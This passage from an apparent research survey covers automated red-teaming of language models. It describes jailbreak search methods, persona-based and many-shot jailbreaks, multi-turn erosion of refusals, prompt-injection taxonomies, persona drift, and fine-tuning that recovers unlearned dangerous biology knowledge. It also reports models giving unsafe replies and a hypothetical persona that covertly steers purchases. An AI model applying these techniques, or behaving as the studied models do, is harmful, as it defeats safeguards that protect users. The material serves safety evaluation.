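The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is higher when an investigator spreads its probability over more prompts. On the web text, preference training alone reduced entropy from 0.90 to 0.40. The next round raised it to 2.58, but its prompts were less effective. An investigator combining all four rounds had an entropy of 1.43, and its best prompts outperformed the best from preference training alone. In a test on 50 harmful requests, both investigators found at least one working prompt among 25 for 98% of the requests. The combined investigator's entropy was 2.08, compared with 0.30 for preference training alone.

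The experiment closest to a persona search used descriptions of personality traits and disorders from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. One model wrote a reply that fit each description, and a second model searched for a prompt that would produce that reply. With 25 prompts per description, the full method succeeded on 80.7% of 3,804 test items against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Without preference training or the Frank–Wolfe rounds, it succeeded on 75.5%.

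These results show that prompts can elicit text expressing a wide range of disordered traits, but not that the model has thousands of personas. The judge was the same model as the target and scored single replies, so one sentence about intrusive thoughts, written because the prompt asked for it, could count as a success.

The conversations used to train an investigator can also affect what it finds. Prompts developed against Llama 3.1 8B worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, for 26% of the 50 harmful requests. The investigator's reverse model had learned from real user conversations, which may include attacks that people had written. When Li, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced these with synthetic conversations, the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to zero, while the investigator still succeeded on every request against Llama 3.1 8B. A tester who saw only the zero for Claude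 would have attributed it to Claude's resistance rather than to the change in training data.

### The propensity bound

All of these methods work poorly on behaviours that almost never appear. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from Transluce explains that rare behaviours give reinforcement learning too little reward to learn from. To address this, Transluce uses the propensity bound, an estimated lower bound on the behaviour's probability. According to the lab's profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, its researchers used the bound to train searchers against open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

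The method adds a proposal model that shows the behaviour more readily than the target model. For each prompt, the proposal model writes a reply, the judge scores it, and the method calculates how likely the target model would have been to write the same reply. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes a reward that combines the judge's score with a correction for the reply's likelihood under the two models. A prompt can therefore get a higher reward by making the target model more likely to write bad replies, even if it has yet to produce one.

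The bound follows from a short calculation. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the target model's probability of reply y, q(y) the proposal model's, and g(y) the judge's grade from 0 to 1. If the judge gives only zeros and ones, the sum of p(y)g(y) over all replies is the elicitation probability, the chance that one reply from the target model shows the behaviour. It is at least the average of g(y)p(y)/q(y) over replies drawn from the proposal model. Since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

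ln Σ p(y)g(y) ≥ average over q of [ln g(y) + ln p(y) − ln q(y)].

The expression in square brackets is the reward for one sampled reply, with the judge's score on a logarithmic scale.

For example, suppose that only two replies show the behaviour, and that the target model gives them with probabilities of 3 and 1 in a million. The true elicitation probability is 4 in a million. If the proposal model generates each reply half the time, the ratios p/q are 6 and 2 in a million, and averaging their logarithms gives a lower bound of about 3.5 in a million. A proposal model that produced only the rarer reply would give a bound of 1 in a million.

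If the searcher finds a prompt that makes both replies ten times as likely, the reward rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, which signals to the searcher that the prompt is better. With direct sampling, 32 replies to that prompt would still have only about one chance in 800 of containing an example. The curriculum paper combines the two signals by also scoring replies drawn directly from the target model. These scores become useful once the searcher has found prompts that sometimes work.

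A lower bound can support the claim that a behaviour is reachable if the judge is right and the tester averages over enough samples. A single sample isn't enough, because the ratio in the example, 6 in a million, is higher than the true probability. But a lower bound can't show that a model is safe, since a low value could mean either that the behaviour is rare or that the proposal model produces the wrong examples of it. The method also requires the probability of a complete reply under the target model, which providers of closed models generally don't disclose.

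### Why searchers settle on one pattern

EMBER's one-turn searchers each wrote a single type of message. Against Qwen3-8B, every generated test on the retraction task accused the model of confusing two concepts. Against Llama 3.1 8B, every test declared the answer wrong and demanded an acknowledgement, and against the Mistral model, every test stated an incorrect answer as fact. In the older, hand-curated benchmark, the most common type of message made up only 37% of the tests.

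The objective rewards converging on a single pattern. If one pattern works 52% of the time and another 50%, a searcher that alternates between them succeeds 51% of the time and can improve by dropping the second, even if the second exposes a different fault. EMBER also omits the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, and that penalty might have preserved some variety. When Huang and colleagues trained separate searchers on single examples, the searchers converged on different patterns, some of which rarely worked on the other examples.

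One pattern is enough to prove that a behaviour can be reached, but relying on one pattern becomes a problem when a developer trains the model to resist it and takes the next search as evidence of safety. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or tool output that a model reads. The attacks used for training clustered around two templates. After training, attacks from an unseen family succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

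The problem also affects searches on recent commercial models. Damianakis and Psounis quote Google's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts each. When the attacker had to use one specific technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. A general search can thus use all its attempts without fully exploiting an effective technique. Damianakis and Psounis also report that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, settled on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender.

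### Searching with an archive

Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of the best prompt found of each kind. Testers choose features that describe a prompt or its result, such as the topic and the tone, and divide the possible combinations into cells. At each step, the searcher takes a prompt from the archive, changes it and sends it to the target model. The new prompt enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the prompt already there. A weak prompt in an unusual cell can therefore stay in the archive long enough to lead to a strong one.

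Dong, Wang and colleagues survey such methods in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) and describe their use in finding prompts that trigger distinct kinds of failure. They also mention variants for noisy evaluations. Searches on language models need these variants because a poor prompt can take over a cell after one lucky reply and keep out better prompts. Testing a winning prompt several times before admitting it reduces this risk but uses more queries.

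In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), the archive is a growing collection of sufficiently different failed tests rather than a set of fixed cells. The searcher recombines and alters features such as politeness, slang, topic and spelling mistakes, and a language model turns each combination into a message. Tests score higher for producing bad replies and for being far from the archive, with distance measured by a model that represents the meaning of texts as lists of numbers. At intervals, the searcher replaces its worst tests with new ones. One version draws these at random, while another draws several candidates and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

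Sorokin and colleagues ran more than a million tests on chat models and in-car assistants. Their safety tests covered six models, including GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Guided search found considerably more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all configurations. Adding a reward for distance reduced the number of failures found but increased their variety on all five systems tested. Choosing the most distant replacements gave the best balance between number and variety. A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between looking for more examples of known failures and looking for more kinds.

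### Measures of breadth

The simplest measure of breadth is the share of categories in which the search found at least one failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six categories, including deceptive alignment, data exfiltration and inappropriate tool use. Its automated search found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while human experts found 12 with the same query budget. The paper reports full category coverage because the search found at least one vulnerability in each category.

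A category count treats one failure the same as a hundred, whereas entropy takes the distribution into account. If a share pᵢ of the failures falls into category i out of K, the normalised entropy is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K.

Normalised entropy ranges from 0, when all failures are in one category, to 1, when every category has the same number. Suppose two searches each find 100 failures, and there are four possible categories. The first search's failures are split 97, 1, 1 and 1, so its category coverage is 100% but its entropy is only 0.12. The second's are split 50, 50, 0 and 0, which lowers coverage to 50% but raises entropy to 0.5, so neither number alone shows which search was broader.

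The share of filled archive cells is like a category count with finer divisions, so it depends on how finely the tester divides the features. It also depends on the number of failures, since more failures usually fill more cells. Sorokin and colleagues therefore compare methods on equally large random samples of failures. They pool the failures from all the methods, group similar ones into clusters and count how many clusters each method reached. This avoids having to guess the types in advance, but a type that no method found can't form a cluster, so a score of 100% would mean only that a method had found every type its competitors found.

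Damianakis and Psounis build their search around their taxonomy, which divides prompt injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, the searcher writes one attack per sub-technique, and the most thorough version revises each failed attack up to three times. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, it found successful attacks in all six classes and for over 90% of the techniques. None of the three searchers compared with it covered more than 65%.

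On Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model Damianakis and Psounis tested, their searcher's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals' in relative terms, and it covered 25% to 400% more classes. With six classes, that range would correspond to five for their searcher and between one and four for the others. The comparison used 97 scenarios and didn't hold computing budgets equal. They didn't test the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget. Scoring a searcher on the taxonomy that guides it is also somewhat circular. To address this, they had a separate procedure label every attack without regard to the intended technique, and they added a measure of diversity that doesn't use the taxonomy.

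### A full taxonomy can miss a persona

Even a search with perfect scores can overlook a persona that the tester didn't look for. For example, a tester might look for four unwanted personas (hostile, flattering, reckless and boastful) and try to bring out each one with system prompts, worked examples and conversations. Each combination of persona and method is a cell, so there are 12 cells. If the search finds five successful contexts for every cell, all the cells are full and normalised entropy is exactly 1.

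Suppose the model can also adopt a persona that is polite and careful but steers purchasing decisions towards one company. The searcher may never ask for purchasing advice. If it does, the judge will find that the reply fits none of the four descriptions. Adding the missing persona to the taxonomy brings the number of cells to 15 and reduces the coverage of the same search from 100% to 80%. The tester could add an "other" category, but the judge would still have to recognise that something was wrong with a polite and plausible recommendation.

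Coverage, as usually defined, also can't measure how thoroughly a tester examined a model that passed. Damianakis and Psounis, Sorokin and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all count the categories in which a search found a failure, so a search that finds none has zero coverage, whether it made ten attempts or ten million. A high score shows that the searcher is versatile and the model is vulnerable in many ways.

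If a search finds nothing, the tester would have to report which cells the searcher tried and how many attempts it made in each. The sweep through 132 sub-techniques could provide this record, but one attempt per cell would usually miss a behaviour that appears in few replies. The tester would also need evidence that the searcher can find the persona in each cell when it is there, for example from tests on a weaker model in which the persona is known to be reachable. Statistical methods can estimate how many types a search has missed, but only for types that the judge would recognise if they appeared.

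## Experiments with assigned roles and long conversations

Testers might measure coverage less arbitrarily with a model's internal activations than with a taxonomy they write themselves. If each persona had its own position in a map of these activations, testers could check which regions a search had reached. Lu and colleagues made such a map by assigning hundreds of roles to three models, then used it to track the models' positions during conversations.

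### Role vectors and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they compiled 275 roles, including consultants, gamers, oracles and ghosts. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked every role the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 replies per role. They also collected the default assistant's replies to the same questions.

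To compute a role vector, they recorded the activation vector in a middle layer at each token of a reply. They averaged over the tokens, then over all the replies that expressed the role. They averaged full and partial role-play separately, so a role could have two vectors. After discarding roles with too few suitable replies, they had 377 to 463 of a possible 550 vectors per model.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Activation vectors have thousands of entries, but 4 components accounted for 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

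So few directions are enough partly because roles overlap. A bard and a ghost differ from a consultant in some of the same ways, and a single direction can capture those shared differences. Another reason is that every role answered the same questions, so averaging removes much of the variation due to the topic of a reply.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. It had fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default assistant close to the consultants' end. On the next nine components, the default assistant was nearer the middle. Later components differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, for example, the second component ran from collectives, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles.

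Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the vectors for full role-play. A reply's position on this axis measures how close the model is to its default persona. They recommend this definition over the first component, which doesn't have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default assistant was not at either end of that component.

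A position on one axis doesn't capture differences at right angles to that axis. Suppose that activation vectors had only two entries, with the default assistant at (4, 1) and the average role at (0, 1). The axis would run along the first entry, so replies at (1, 5) and (1, −5) would have the same position on it despite being far apart. In the same way, an angel and a demon can be equally far from the assistant along the axis.

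When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant's end of the axis, all three models became more likely to adopt an assigned identity. They also tested persona-based jailbreaks, which assign a character who would be likely to comply with a harmful request. Without any intervention, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same harmful questions without an assigned character. When the researchers stopped the activations of Qwen and Llama from moving too far from the assistant's end, harmful replies to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks.

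### Which conversations cause drift

A model can also move away from the default assistant without being assigned a role, which researchers call persona drift. To study it, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The target models received no system prompt. They stayed close to the default assistant in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. All three target models drifted much further in conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI.

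The drift depended mainly on the latest user message. The researchers represented the meaning of each message as a list of numbers and used those numbers to predict the reply's position on the Assistant Axis. The numbers accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the default assistant. Emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away.

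An assigned persona can fade quickly. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and it answered several unethical questions in character. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's activations returned to the assistant's range. It refused the next harmful request in half of the samples. A searcher that places harmless questions between its test questions may therefore lose the persona under study.

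System prompts also lose influence over time. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of chatting with itself. According to Lu and colleagues, Li's team attributed the drift to the model attending less to its system prompt as the conversation went on.

Drift makes harmful replies more likely but not certain. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then tested each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The model's position after the opening turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Openings that left the model near the default assistant very rarely led to harmful replies. Openings that moved it away only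 sometimes did, because some of the alternative characters were harmless.

### Drift that activations during a task may not reveal

The finding that coding keeps a model in its default persona may not hold when developers use models as coding agents, in sessions that can last for hours. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured drift in 57 such sessions donated by developers. At several points in a session, they copied the context, used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question would not affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.

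A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled the default assistant. In a test of 23 models on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. For example, a model that said it had no preferences after the filler would choose Python after hours of coding. The gap was already there at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily. It also remained when the software condensed the earlier conversation into a summary.

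The size of this effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but the five judges that Ding and colleagues compared disagreed even on whether the gap was positive or negative. Models changed their tone and their willingness to express preferences but kept identifying themselves as AI assistants, which is a smaller change than adopting a persona with different values. A September 2026 extension of the study to newer models found gaps ranging from near zero for GPT-6 to 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5.

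These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. If a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, the model can look like the default assistant during a coding session as long as the messages are about code. The session's effect may appear only when someone changes the subject. A searcher that judges only the replies within the original task would miss this effect, but it could test for it by copying the context and asking the model a fixed set of questions there.

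### The map as a measure of coverage

A tester could measure coverage by dividing the role map's components into intervals and recording which of the resulting cells a search reached. The main argument for this is that the map has few dimensions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the small number of dimensions as evidence that persona vectors form a structured space rather than a collection of unrelated directions. Lu and colleagues found a similar structure when they repeated the procedure with 240 traits, such as "calm" and "flippant", instead of roles. Four components accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama.

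Even a few dimensions can produce many cells. With five intervals per component, Gemma's four components give 625 cells and Qwen's eight give 390,625. Llama's 19 give about 19 trillion, far more than any search could fill. A tester could instead measure how far each point on the map is from the nearest tested context, but covering 19 dimensions closely would still take a very large number of tests.

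The map also covers only personas that prompts have already brought out. Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each role and kept only the replies that expressed it. If those prompts failed to bring out a role, it is missing from the map, even though a long conversation might have brought it out. The personas that are hardest to reach are therefore the most likely to be missing, and they matter most for a claim that a persona is absent. Lu and colleagues suspect that their data don't capture every dimension of persona, and suggest adding roles brought out by multi-turn conversations or by writing the start of the model's reply.

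Even a persona in the data can disappear when the tester keeps only the main components. Suppose there are 400 role vectors, all equally far from the average, and one of them differs from the average in a direction that no other vector shares. That direction accounts for 1/400, or 0.25%, of the total variance. The components that explain the first 70% of the variance would almost certainly leave it out, and the persona would then be indistinguishable from the average of all the roles.

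The components of the role map explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on 18,777 assistant replies from ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues attribute the rest mostly to the content and syntax of the replies, which is plausible because the chats cover many topics. The low share therefore doesn't prove that the map is missing personas, but nobody has shown that the unexplained variance is unrelated to personas.

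Distances on the map may also mislead if the underlying space is curved, because two personas that appear close on a flat map can be far apart. *PersonaManifold* (2026) estimates that personas in three smaller models occupy a curved space of 15 to 23 dimensions. Professional roles form dense clusters, while fictional characters lie in regions of negative curvature, where neighbouring points tend to spread apart. The same number of tests may therefore cover those regions less thoroughly.

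A tester could also describe personas by their components instead of their positions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector down into features that people can often interpret. It compares the assistant with four role-play personas and finds between 9 and 24 features that all five share. A tester could record which features a search had activated, but would also have to cover combinations of them, because an unwanted persona might be a new combination of features already recorded.

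The role map is still useful for detecting a narrow search. If a thousand contexts all leave the model near the default assistant, the search has missed regions that simple role prompts can reach. But a search that visited the whole map could still miss the polite persona that steers purchases towards one company, because that persona's activations might differ from the assistant's only when someone asks for purchasing advice.

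### Many examples in one context

The role prompts used to make the map were short, but a longer context can contain many examples of the behaviour a searcher wants. Many-shot jailbreaking puts a series of invented exchanges in the context, in which an assistant behaves badly, and follows them with a new request. Adding more exchanges makes the model more likely to continue the pattern.

Anil and colleagues (2024) found that this relationship follows a power law in a range of models. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If p is the probability that the model gives the demonstrated reply after n examples, the law has the general form

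−ln p = C × n⁻ᵃ,

where C sets the starting level and a determines how quickly additional examples take effect. Ackerman and Panickssery average −ln p over the tokens of the reply, but a whole reply is easier to picture. With C = 8 and a = 0.5, the probability is about 2% after 4 examples, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256.

Each additional example has less effect than the one before. In the simplest version of the mixture argument, every piece of text adds the same amount of evidence for the bad source, so −ln p would fall in a straight line until that source was about as likely as the good one. The power law fits better with a version in which each new example adds slightly less evidence than the last.

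It matters to a tester whether safety training changes C or a. Suppose training doubles C to 16 and leaves a at 0.5. The probability of the bad reply after 4 examples then falls from 2% to 0.03%, so a search limited to short contexts would probably find nothing. But 256 examples would still bring the probability to 37%, the level that 64 examples reached before. If training instead reduced a to zero, adding examples would have no effect.

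Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning can slow the rise in a model's failure rate as bad examples are added to the prompt, whereas earlier work had suggested that it changes only the starting rate. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 training examples, which included ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. On one set of harmful questions, the original model replied appropriately 94% of the time after 4 bad examples but was highly vulnerable after 48. Fine-tuning almost eliminated failures at 48.

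They also extrapolated the curve, and expect the fine-tuned model to start failing on the same questions at about 256 examples. That would take around 32,000 tokens, four times the limit in their experiments but well within the 128,000 or so that Llama 3.1 models accept. The fine-tuned model might therefore still fail within that range, although the estimate comes from a single small model.

An interface can also provide some protection. Ackerman and Panickssery tested attacks that had to imitate the markers between user and assistant turns because the interface removed the real ones. Removing the real markers was enough to eliminate failures on three of their four datasets at the longest lengths tested. The defence doesn't work when callers can write the assistant's earlier turns themselves, as Anthropic's API allows.

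### Long adversarial conversations

In many-shot jailbreaking, the searcher writes the assistant's bad replies. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied conversations in which the model writes all of its own replies and a user keeps pursuing the same harmful goal. They tested three open-weight models on one request for specialised medical advice and one for information about weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, so neither side was more capable than the other. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every message safe or unsafe.

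For short conversations, the researchers generated two alternatives at every turn, which produced 2,048 complete paths by the assistant's sixth reply, and repeated this with ten random seeds. For longer conversations, where there are too many paths to generate them all, they sampled 2,500 separate conversations per model and request, each with 51 assistant replies. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labeled safe.

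| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In four of the six rows, a test of first replies found no failures, but by the sixth reply, between 39% and 57% of replies were unsafe. The perfect first-reply scores are also limited evidence because each row had only 20 first replies, two from each of ten seeds. A failure that occurs once in ten replies would be absent from a sample of that size about 12% of the time.

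Salmani and Lewis measured the user's messages and the assistant's replies separately to check whether the decline came from a user who became more aggressive. The user's messages generally became safer as the conversation went on, and after about 15 to 20 exchanges roughly half or more of them counted as safe. The assistant's replies still kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the assistant's earlier concessions remained in the context and made further ones more likely.

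The classifier may label a message such as "Go on to the next step" safe even though it pursues the harmful goal very effectively. The accumulating harmful requests might also affect how the classifier judges later replies, and the researchers used no second classifier or human reviewers to check its labels. Repetition, length and earlier concessions increased together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the decline.

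The result seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters most. But Lu and colleagues measured positions on the Assistant Axis, while Salmani and Lewis measured harmful replies, and a model can give harmful advice in its usual helpful tone. The conversations also differed, because most of those in the drift experiment had no harmful goal and so gave the model few concessions to build on. To separate the effect of the history from that of the latest message, a tester could make the same final request after different histories, much as Ding and colleagues did with their test questions.

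### Searches that stop after a few turns

Salmani and Lewis kept counting after a conversation had gone wrong, so their figures don't show when the first failure occurred. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this for ten models that played companions, such as friends or romantic partners, to simulated users. Each user pushed the model towards one of 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation and self-harm. The models saw only their character description and the conversation. The average share of unsafe dialogues rose from 9.8% with one turn to 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven.

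A longer dialogue gives a model more opportunities to fail, so these figures don't show that the models became less safe with each turn. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, 51% of seven-turn dialogues would contain at least one unsafe reply, far more than Liao and colleagues observed. Salmani and Lewis provide better evidence of a decline because they report the rate at each point in the conversation.

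For a search that stops early, however, the timing of the first failure matters more than its cause. Only 16.4% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues failed on the first reply, and a search that stopped after three turns would have recorded 43.6% of the unsafe dialogues as safe. About 5% of all seven-turn dialogues failed on the first reply, roughly half the rate for one-turn dialogues, perhaps because the simulated users began less directly when they had more time. If so, a short test is not equivalent to the beginning of a long one.

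Stopping early would also miss more unsafe behavior in some models than in others. Gemini 3.8 Flash's unsafe rate levelled off at about 8% after five turns, while Qwen3-32B's was still rising at seven turns, when it reached 57.9%. A tester could use such a curve to decide when to stop, although a level curve over seven turns is weak evidence of the rate at turn fifty.

Short conversations can still be better for finding as many failures as possible. With a budget of 700 replies, a tester could run 700 one-turn dialogues or 100 seven-turn dialogues. At the average rates in the companion study, the short dialogues would produce about 69 failures and the long ones about 28. EMBER's results also favoured short conversations, though partly because of weaknesses in the searcher. But one-turn dialogues would not find a persona that only appears after several turns.

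## Experiments comparing contexts with changes to weights and activations

A search tests only the contexts it tries, whether they are short or long conversations. A tester with access to the weights can also change the model slightly and see whether the unwanted behaviour appears. If one step of training brings out behaviour that thousands of prompts did not, the model may have been capable of it all along.

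### Why input tests give a lower bound

A search gives a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour. Further searching can raise that bound but can't turn it into an upper limit. Suppose that five prompts bring a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge to 25%, 26%, 27%, 28% and 28%. A sixth prompt could still bring it to 70%. The lower bound may also be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the tester should try the best prompt again on new questions before reporting its score.

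Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, propose a remedy from safety engineering. Engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect. Testers can likewise subject a model to tampering attacks, which directly alter its weights or internal activations, something a user can't do by typing. A model that withstands these attacks would probably withstand prompts as well.

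### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues tested this idea on models with hidden knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, to Llama 3 8B Instruct. The targeted knowledge was biology with dangerous uses. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They measured how much of the knowledge remained with a multiple-choice test, on which random guessing would score about 25%.

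They then ran 11 attacks on every model. Five changed the input. Two of these used the model's gradients to choose tokens, one built a string from tokens that the model considered probable, one had a language model write and revise a suffix, and one used a prompt written by hand. The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two added optimised disturbances to its activations, and one deleted 15% of its weights. One fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by adjusting all the weights and the other by training only small added matrices (LoRA).

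Every attack had to work across all the questions, which ruled out prompts that only force the right letter for one question. A context must meet a similar requirement to bring out a persona. The table shows test scores for the original model and for the best version from each unlearning method.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
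| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Against Representation Rerouting, the best of five prompt attacks gained two points, while tampering gained 40. A tester who had only prompts would therefore have concluded that the method worked almost perfectly. The one method that largely withstood tampering, Tamper Attack Resistance, left a model that could barely write fluent text, so the study has no example of a useful model that withstands tampering.

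Recovering the hidden knowledge also took little compute. In one attack, a single training step on 64 harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, while the gradient-based prompt searches ran the model thousands of times. One step on harmless papers could hardly have taught the model the dangerous material, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

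### How well tampering predicts prompt attacks

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers raised the score at least as much as the best input attack did. Che and colleagues then tried an attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most of the team had no access to the attack's details. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. They conclude that a few steps of fine-tuning can provide a conservative estimate of the risk from untried input attacks, one more likely to overstate the risk than understate it.

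This pattern is empirical and has exceptions. Five models did worse against the institute's attack than fine-tuning would have suggested, and on the original model, which had no suppressed knowledge to recover, the best prompt slightly outperformed the best tampering attack. The 65 models are also less varied than 65 independently trained models would be, because they all derive from one small model and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs.

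A conservative estimate only gives an upper bound on the risk, whereas a correlation can help a tester tell which of two models is more vulnerable. The gentler forms of tampering (perturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text) were all more successful on models that were more vulnerable to input attacks. Correlations with the institute's attack were weaker, and were clear only for weight deletion and Wikipedia fine-tuning. Che and colleagues also predicted the success of the worst input attack from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

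The five input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that resists one will tend to resist the others. Five failed attacks are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent failures would be. The same applies when a context search runs several similar algorithms and finds nothing.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models that differed in how firmly they refused harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to outperform prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation between the success of tampering and that of the main input attacks. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of Cascade, a multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. This gives some hope that a quick change to the weights can provide information about long conversations, which take a lot of compute to search.

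The predictions were less successful across tasks. After accounting for a model's score on the first biology test, Che and colleagues found that most tampering results were only weakly related to its score on the institute's own test of biological capability. Personas have less in common with multiple-choice biology than the two biology tests have with each other, so we can't assume the 64 out of 65 result holds for personas.

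Fine-tuning is also harder to use as a test for personas than for knowledge, because training on rude replies will make almost any model rude, including one that no prompt could have made rude before. Such a test would find that nearly every model has nearly every persona, which is a conservative estimate but of no practical use. The biology result was informative because the training papers didn't contain the answers, so a comparable test for a persona would have to use training data that doesn't display that persona.

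### Prompting and steering the same personas

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared it with prompting as a way to give a model each of 25 personas. They built the personas from the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten personas were high or low on one trait, others combined several, one was neutral, and four represented manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic characters.

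Each persona had a system prompt of about 50 words. In a second version, the prompt came with five harmless sample exchanges in character. For steering, the researchers took 200 pairs of sentences per trait, one sentence expressing the high end and one the low end. They averaged the differences between the activations in each pair and scaled the result to length 1. With vₜ for the vector of trait t, the model's activation h becomes

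h + α Σ dₜvₜ,

where dₜ is +1 for high and −1 for low, and α sets the strength. For a persona that is both conscientious and agreeable, the sum is just the two trait vectors added together. They applied this at eight layers and at every token, with α = 1 in the main experiment.

The models then answered about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including medicine, violence and privacy, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled each reply safe or unsafe. Each condition combined one model, persona, method and area. The prompted versions ran three times each, giving 4,800 prompted and 768 steered conditions, or 5,568 in total. The table shows the average share of unsafe replies. The first column shows the neutral persona, which the other averages exclude.

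| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Llama looks like the safest of the four models under persona prompts but by far the least safe under steering. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that a tester who uses only one method can miss a model's main weakness.

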